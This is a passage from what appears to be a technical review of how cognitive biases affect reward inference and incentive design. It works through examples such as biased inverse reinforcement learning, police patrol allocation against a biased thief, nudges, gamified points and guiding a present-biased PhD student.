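If v is above zero, forced failures do produce a difference. With v = 0.8, the person perceives 80 per cent of the forced failures on arm 2 as successes, compared with 65 per cent of its normal results. Making the arm fail every time therefore makes it look better to them, while an unbiased person would abandon it. Biechy and colleagues leave open how many rounds this would take and whether an observer could detect confirmation bias without interfering.

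### Inferring goals from biased choices

These ambiguities matter in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. Most methods assume that the person is optimal or makes only random errors. Suppose a modeller sees someone take action a and wants to know how much they value its better outcome, which is really 5. The modeller already knows the other outcomes and the probabilities. If x is the unknown value, an unbiased person takes a only if

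0.1x + 0.9 × 2 > 2.5,

so the modeller concludes that x is above 7 and rules out the truth. With the right distortion in the model, the same choice implies only that x is above about 3.5.

Chan and colleagues tested this on a larger scale by simulating people with known rewards and biases. When they treated systematically biased people as merely noisy, their inferences about the rewards were often worse than their initial guess before seeing any behaviour. In one grid, for example, a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby prize because they cannot see as far as a larger one. A modeller who assumes only random error concludes that the person values the two prizes about equally.

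If the modeller knew the bias, however, biased people often revealed more about their rewards than perfectly rational ones. A rational person choosing between two sure rewards reveals only which is larger. A softmax chooser with β = 1 also reveals the size of the difference, because they pick the better option 73 per cent of the time if the gap is 1 and 88 per cent if it is 2. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all of them, and so revealed almost nothing about which one they had. A driver who planned only three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake, depending on how much they valued speed, and this behaviour revealed about half of the information needed to identify the reward function.

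In randomly generated MDPs, every kind of bias that Chan and colleagues tried improved reward inference at some strength, except their version of prospect theory. It probably didn't help because an increasing f keeps sure rewards in the same order, so it often leaves behaviour unchanged and adds no information about the reward. Their version distorts only the outcomes, so the result does not show whether the probability weights in Wu and colleagues' model would help.

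The modeller does not always need to know the exact strength of a bias, because in many of the simulations, assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength still worked much better than assuming random error. This is encouraging if κ could be 0.6 or 0.7, but less so if it could be below or above 1, as the security games suggest.

Another option is to assume the person is unbiased and explain the odd behaviour with an unusual reward. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, tried this with a simulated driver who tends to ignore ice. They fitted an unbiased driver to this behaviour by adding bonuses for driving on ice and adjusting the driver's randomness and discounting. The best fit was poor. The original driver used two icy patches about equally often, while the fitted driver mostly avoided one of them and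 sometimes failed to reach the goal. A more flexible reward might have fitted better, but it could also have fitted almost any behaviour.

### Learning the bias from data

Learning both a person's bias and their reward from behaviour requires some other assumption, however much behaviour is observed. Shah and colleagues explain why, citing a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann. Any reward function fits the data perfectly if the person's "bias" is to ignore it and always follow the observed policy, so the data cannot rule out any reward. Observing the person in many different tasks does not fully solve the problem, because someone who perfectly maximises a reward behaves exactly like someone who perfectly minimises its negative.

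Shah and colleagues therefore assume that people plan in the same way in similar tasks. They also assume either that people are close to optimal or that the modeller already knows what they want in some of the tasks. They tested both versions on 12 types of simulated people moving around a grid. Six types made no random errors and six chose by softmax. Each group of six contained one unbiased type and five biased ones, including myopic and overconfident people. The table averages their results for each group and shows how much of the maximum true reward an optimal planner would earn by acting on the inferred rewards.

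| Method | People without noise | People with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner, assumes optimal people | 96% | 48% |
| Neural network, assumes optimal people | 87% | 47% |
| Neural network, assumes softmax | 75% | 85% |
| Neural network, learns the bias, some rewards known | 87% | 92% |
| Neural network, learns the bias, no rewards known | 87% | 86% |

The neural networks that learned the bias did better overall than the other networks, but Shah and colleagues conclude that the inaccuracy of neural networks outweighs this benefit. For an unbiased person without noise, the exact planner achieved 98 per cent and the network that learned from known rewards achieved 87 per cent.

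The full results are more favourable to learning than that comparison, because the exact planner did badly when people made random errors. Assuming that people were optimal did little harm when they were biased but consistent. The exact planner achieved between 96 and 99 per cent for every such type except the myopic one, where it achieved 88. In these grids, it is often enough to learn where the best prize is, and most of the biased people still went there.

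Shah and colleagues' method relied heavily on the assumption that people are close to optimal, which they built in by first training the network to imitate an optimal planner. Without this step, the network that had no known rewards earned almost no reward. The alternative is to start from tasks where the modeller already knows what people want, such as an experiment that pays participants for each point. The modeller then has to assume that participants care only about those payments and that they have the same bias outside the experiment.

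## Setting rewards for a person who misperceives them

To set rewards well, a designer has to predict how the person facing them would respond to each possible setting, and a model of that person's bias helps with this. The designer first sets the rewards, or the resources behind them, and the person then acts on the rewards they perceive. Some designers exploit the bias, which leaves the person with less true reward, and others correct it, which leaves the person with more.

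### Patrol hours in San Francisco

Wu and colleagues exploit the bias. Their defender divides 400 police patrol hours among 35 intersections in the north-east of San Francisco, which form a grid of seven rows and five columns. C(s) is the number of crimes within 500 feet of intersection s during four weeks of October 2018, and U(s) is the number of patrol hours there. A thief who reaches s gets a true reward of

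R(s) = C(s) / U(s),

which feels like R(s)^0.88. The thief starts at a random intersection and moves up, down, left or right for 20 steps, ending up at the intended intersection at least 95 per cent of the time. The proportional rule turns the perceived rewards into choices. The defender tries to minimise the thief's total true reward, while keeping the chance that the thief reaches any of three sensitive intersections to at most 0.3.

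An extra patrol hour at one intersection lowers the reward there but also makes the thief visit others more often, so the defender has to choose all 35 numbers together.

### Why the problem is hard to solve

In a *convex* optimisation problem, any weighted average of two allowed solutions is also allowed, and the value being minimised is no higher there than the same weighted average of its values at the two solutions. A search that keeps improving therefore cannot get stuck at a second-best solution. Some problems, including *geometric programs*, become convex when one replaces each quantity by its logarithm. A geometric program can require a sum of products to be at most a single product, but cannot require the two to be equal.

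The patrol problem contains forbidden equalities. Suppose two intersections must share exactly 400 hours. Splits of 100 and 300 or 300 and 100 are both allowed, but the midpoint between them on a logarithmic scale gives each intersection about 173 hours, for a total of only 346.

This equality is harmless, because the defender could require at most 400 hours instead. Spreading any spare hours in proportion would lower every reward without changing the thief's choices, so the best allocation uses all 400. The obstacle is the choice rule, which requires each move's probability, multiplied by the total perceived reward of all the moves, to exactly equal that move's perceived reward.

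Wu and colleagues get around this by solving a series of easier problems:

1. Start with equal hours everywhere and calculate the thief's choices.
2. Replace each troublesome sum with a single product that has the same value and slope at the current allocation. With 200 hours at each of two intersections, U₁ + U₂ becomes 2√(U₁U₂). At 220 and 180 hours, this gives 398 instead of 400, so it is accurate nearby.
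3. Solve the resulting geometric program, which standard software can do efficiently.
4. Rescale the hours to add up to 400, recalculate the thief's choices and return to step 2. Stop when the expected reward changes by less than 0.0001.

The starting allocation may break the limit on sensitive intersections, so the method allows violations at first and penalises them more heavily with each round.

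The procedure took 32 rounds and 230 seconds. The thief's expected total reward was 117.15, and the chance of reaching a sensitive intersection was 0.192. About 0.086 of that chance is unavoidable because the thief starts at one of the three sensitive intersections with probability 3/35. One sensitive intersection, with 48 crimes nearby, received 106 hours, about nine times an equal share.

This allocation is a local optimum, so no small change would improve it. A search from a different starting point might find a better one.

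### Does the design deceive the thief?

In the published version of their paper, Wu and colleagues call the thief "deceived" because the thief expects more reward than they get, but the optimisation doesn't require this overestimate. The defender minimises true reward, and the perceived reward matters only through its effect on the thief's choices.

The reported total suggests that the thief usually expects less than the true reward. The total covers 21 visits, including the starting point, so the true reward averages about 5.6 per visit. Because x^0.88 flattens as x grows, the felt reward averages at most 4.5. Probability weights would have to raise that average by more than a fifth to match the true one.

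Whether the thief expects too much depends on the units, because the curve x^0.88 raises numbers below 1 and lowers numbers above 1. If the defender measured patrols in minutes instead of hours, every reward would be 60 times smaller, and most would probably fall below 1 and seem larger to the thief than they are. The thief's choices and the best allocation would still be the same.

The preprint does not show how much the defender gains by modelling the bias, because Wu and colleagues report no allocation designed for a thief who perceives rewards accurately. They also give no expected reward for an equal allocation of hours, so the benefit of the optimisation as a whole is unknown.

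A smaller example suggests that the gain from modelling the outcome distortion may be tiny. Suppose a thief makes one choice between a busy corner with 40 crimes and a quiet one with 10, always gets where they intend to go, and the defender has 20 hours. The table gives the thief's expected true reward:

| Hours at busy and quiet corner | Proportional, true perception | Proportional, distorted | Greedy |
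|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 3.400 | 3.316 | 4.000 |
| 16 and 4 | 2.500 | 2.500 | 2.500 |
| 14.82 and 5.18 (best for true perception) | 2.379 | 2.371 | 2.699 |
| 14.73 and 5.27 (best for distorted perception) | 2.379 | 2.371 | 2.716 |

Accounting for the distortion moves about five minutes of patrol time from one corner to the other and lowers the thief's reward by 0.0005. Probability weights could matter more on the real map, but the thief's moves nearly always succeed there.

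### Changing rewards in advance or at the moment of choice

In *Environment Design for Biased Decision Makers*, Yu and Ho study a more general problem, in which the designer and the person may want different things. The person has a time-related bias, either a short planning horizon or a form of present bias.

The designer can change the rewards before the person starts, at a cost equal to the size of each change. The designer can instead offer a bonus at the moment of choice, which Yu and Ho call a nudge. The bonus must be at least as large as the difference in perceived value between the action the person prefers and the action the designer wants.

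For example, a myopic Sam values partying at 8 and relaxing at 6 when healthy. Adding slightly more than 2 points to the reward for relaxing would keep Sam at home. Under Yu and Ho's accounting, changing the reward costs about 2 once, however often Sam relaxes. A nudge costs about 2 every weekend, for a discounted total of about 20 with γ = 0.9. That total exceeds the 13.75 points Sam gains by relaxing, although Sam also receives the payments.

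Nudges can still use less of the designer's budget when there are many states, because a nudge counts against the budget only in states the person visits. In Yu and Ho's simulations on a grid of 100 squares, nudges generally needed much smaller budgets than changes to the rewards.

Both problems are NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. For changed rewards, Yu and Ho replace the person's greedy choices with softmax, so that behaviour changes smoothly with the rewards and the designer can improve them gradually. For nudges, they assume the person breaks ties in the designer's favour. The designer can then calculate the cost of each nudge in advance and find the best set efficiently with linear programming.

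They tested both designs on 300 online workers, who each played six navigation games for bonuses and could see only the rewards within one, two or three squares. The designer and the players had the same goal, so a designer who assumed that players planned perfectly would have changed nothing. The group without changes therefore shows what happens when a designer ignores the players' short-sightedness, a comparison that the patrol study lacks.

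| | No change | Changed rewards | Nudges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain in points | – | 142.9 | 119.2 |
| Average cost in points | – | 73.7 | 50.3 |
| Moves that match the short-sighted model | 53.8% | 54.2% | 68.7% |
| Moves that match the standard model | 33.2% | 36.9% | 45.9% |

After costs, the two designs gained almost the same amount, about 69 points. They worked even though the model correctly predicted only slightly more than half of the moves in two of the groups. But the experiment made people short-sighted by hiding distant rewards, so it shows that a designer can help people who lack information. Helping people who have the information and ignore it may be harder.

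### Points that make the short-sighted choice right

Another way to correct myopia is to make the immediate reward reflect future rewards. Potential shaping does this when Φ is the best achievable value of each state, as in Sam's example earlier. Lieder and Griffiths, in *Helping people make better decisions using optimal gamification*, tested the idea with a game in which 250 online participants flew an aeroplane between six cities. Participants won or lost points on each flight, and the game then had a one-in-six chance of ending.

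The only profitable route is a loop through four cities: Smithsville, Jonesville, Williamsville, Bakersville and back to Smithsville. It earns 140 − 30 − 70 − 30 = 10 points. At Williamsville, the player has to accept a loss of 70 although the other flight loses only 30. The shaped rewards remove this conflict:

| City | Best flight, original | Other flight, original | Best flight, shaped | Other flight, shaped |
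|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smithsville | 140 | 30 | 2 | −76 |
| Jonesville | −30 | −70 | 2 | −5 |
| Williamsville | −70 | −30 | 2 | −12 |
| Bakersville | −30 | −70 | 2 | −42 |

The best flights are worth 2 instead of 0 because Lieder and Griffiths added a constant to keep the average reward the same. The median participant lost 18.75 points per game without help and gained 5.00 with the shaped rewards, with both scores calculated using the original rewards.

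A simpler bonus scheme did not help. It added 50 points for every flight that brought the plane closer to Smithsville, without a penalty for flying away. The median participant lost 21.25 points. Many followed a loop from Jonesville to Clarksville to Smithsville and back, which earns nothing under the original rewards. With two bonuses, it earns 100 points over three flights, or about 33 per flight. The profitable loop also collects two bonuses, but it earns 110 points over four flights, or 27.5 per flight. The scheme thus made the unprofitable loop earn more per flight, and participants' choices at Jonesville got worse with practice.

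Calculating ideal shaped rewards requires knowing the value of every state. When Lieder and Griffiths instead estimated these values roughly from the distance to Smithsville, the median loss was 5.00, which was better than with no help but worse than with the exact method.

This method corrects myopia but not a misjudged risk. The choice between actions a and b has no later consequences, so the method subtracts the same amount from both options, and someone who perceives that amount correctly still chooses a. Offsetting the misperceived probabilities would require a separate bonus for b.

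*Gamification of Behavior Change* (Lieder, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used computed points outside the laboratory to help people develop a habit of drinking water before meals. In its model, the state is the strength of the habit, which increases with each success and decreases with each failure. The points reflect how much that change reduces future effort, so an early success earns more points than a success when the habit is nearly formed.

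During the 40-day experiment, the 43 people who received points reported drinking the water 14.71 times on average, compared with 11.64 times for the 48 people who used the same chatbot without points. The difference in behaviour disappeared after the points stopped, and the groups did not differ in how strong they felt the habit had become. The points appear to have changed people's immediate rewards without changing their later choices.

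An alternative is to train the person. In *A cognitive tutor for helping people overcome present bias*, Lieder, Callaway and colleagues had participants plan three-step routes on which the largest gains and losses came last. Participants paid a dollar to reveal each reward, which showed the researchers whether they looked ahead. When a participant made a poor choice of which reward to reveal, a computer tutor imposed a delay and pointed out a better choice. After training, tutored participants earned 36.2 dollars per round in the game, compared with 24.6 for those who had practised without the tutor. In a later experiment, tutored participants did better on a harder task the next day than people who had only read about the strategy, but only as well as people who had watched a demonstration.

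### Steering someone through a project

A designer can also change which actions are available and leave the rewards as they are. Belova, Dementiev and colleagues (2024), in *How to Guide a Present-Biased Agent Through Prescribed Tasks?*, give the example of Alice, a PhD student with present bias b = 3. She values her degree at 24 points and gives up if the total perceived cost exceeds 24.

Every route to the degree starts with a project that costs 6. After that, Alice can follow route 1, which costs 2 + 2 + 2, route 2, which costs 1 + 6, or route 3, which costs 1 + 3 + 7. Routes 2 and 3 share the project that costs 1. Her perceived costs change as she goes:

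| Alice's position | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 24 | 25 | 29 |
| After the first project | 10 | 9 | 13 |
| After the project that costs 1 | – | 18 | 16 |

She sets out on route 1, switches to route 2 and finishes on route 3. Her total effort is 17, whereas staying on route 1 would have taken 12.

Alice's supervisor, Bob, wants her to do the project that takes 6 units of effort at the end of route 2. If he removes the other routes, her perceived effort at the start is 25 and she gives up there. But if he removes only the project that takes 3 units, she still sets out on route 1, switches to route 2 and completes the project he wants. Her total effort falls from 17 to 13.

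Bob's solution helps Alice but also exploits her. He keeps route 1 available only to persuade her to start, and he relies on her not foreseeing that she will leave it. A sophisticated Alice would foresee ending up on route 2 and would never start.

Such a solution is hard to find in larger projects. With 100 tasks, there are 161,700 ways to remove three and about 17 trillion ways to remove ten. Belova and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, no method can avoid this kind of growth in general, even if the designer cares about only one task. The problem is manageable if the designer removes few tasks and every route is short.

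Belova, Dementiev and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent*, look for the smallest number of tasks to add or remove. They proved that this problem is NP-hard even for projects whose network of tasks is almost a tree. (In an actual tree there is only one route, so there is nothing to design.) For the proof, they construct projects in which the remaining work must require exactly the right total effort. If it requires more, the person never approaches the desired task, and if it requires less, the person turns away before reaching it. Finding the right removals is then as hard as picking one number from each of several lists to reach an exact sum.

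They also give an algorithm whose running time grows roughly as

Lᵏ,

where L is the number of different total costs that a route to the goal can have from any point, and k is proportional to *treewidth*, a measure of how far the network is from being a tree. If no route has more than 10 tasks and each task costs a whole number of hours up to 20, L is at most 201. Rounding the costs can therefore make the calculation much easier, although a solution that depends on an exact total may not survive the rounding.

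### When the assumed bias is wrong

Bob's solution works only if b is above 2 and no higher than 3. If b is below 2, Alice stays on route 1 and skips the project he wants. If b is above 3, she never starts. The example sets b at exactly 3, so Bob would lose his student if he underestimated her bias even slightly.

The patrol design is much less sensitive to the outcome exponent than to the choice rule. In the example with two corners, the defender loses 0.0005 by treating a distorted thief as undistorted, but about 0.22 by treating a greedy thief as a proportional chooser, because the greedy thief always goes to the busy corner, where the reward is 2.716 instead of 2.5. If the defender is unsure, they can split the hours 16 and 4. Both corners then have a reward of 2.5, so the thief gets the same amount whatever their bias or choice rule. The defender loses about 0.13 with this split if the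 thief is a proportional chooser.

Wrongly assuming that a short-sighted person plans ahead can be far more harmful to the designer. Yu and Ho prove that a designer who makes this mistake may obtain an arbitrarily small fraction of the achievable reward. For example, suppose the designer gains 100 if a person goes right and 1 if they go left. Going left gives the person a reward of 1 now, and going right gives them nothing now or later. If the designer adds a bonus of 2 at the second step on the right, a planner goes right, but a myopic person never considers the bonus and goes left. With the same bonus at the first step, both would go right.

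Potential shaping avoids this problem when outcomes are certain, as in the flight game, because the designer does not need to know how far ahead the person looks.

This is less reliable when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a myopic Sam believes the chance of staying healthy after a party is 77 per cent when it is actually 50, and the designer awards points according to how the weekend turns out. The shaped reward for the party is then 4 if Sam stays healthy and −9 otherwise, so partying feels worth about 1 on average. Relaxing is worth 0, so Sam still parties. If the designer instead deducts the true average of 10.5 points for choosing to party, regardless of what happens, partying feels worth about −1.4 and Sam relaxes.

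Bonuses that correct for distorted probability weights depend much more on the assumed distortion. Under Wu and colleagues' formula with κ = 0.6, a designer would have to add about 0.32 to both outcomes of action b before a greedy person chose it over a, which is more than the 0.2 the person loses by choosing a. If κ were 0.5, the person would still choose a with this bonus. If the person had the S-shaped weights from the poaching game, they would choose b without a bonus.

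In *On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design*, Savas, Gupta and Topcu (2020) study a designer who wants to lead a myopic person to a target at the lowest worst-case cost, but knows only that the person has one of several possible reward functions. This problem is PSPACE-hard in general, so it is probably harder than the NP-hard problems above. It becomes easy if one type of person always demands the largest incentives, because the designer can plan for that type alone.

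The same approach works for the choice between a and b if the designer knows only that κ is between 0.5 and 1. The strongest distortion requires the largest bonus, so adding about 0.59 to both outcomes of b is enough for everyone in that range. For a person with κ = 0.6, this is nearly twice the bonus needed.
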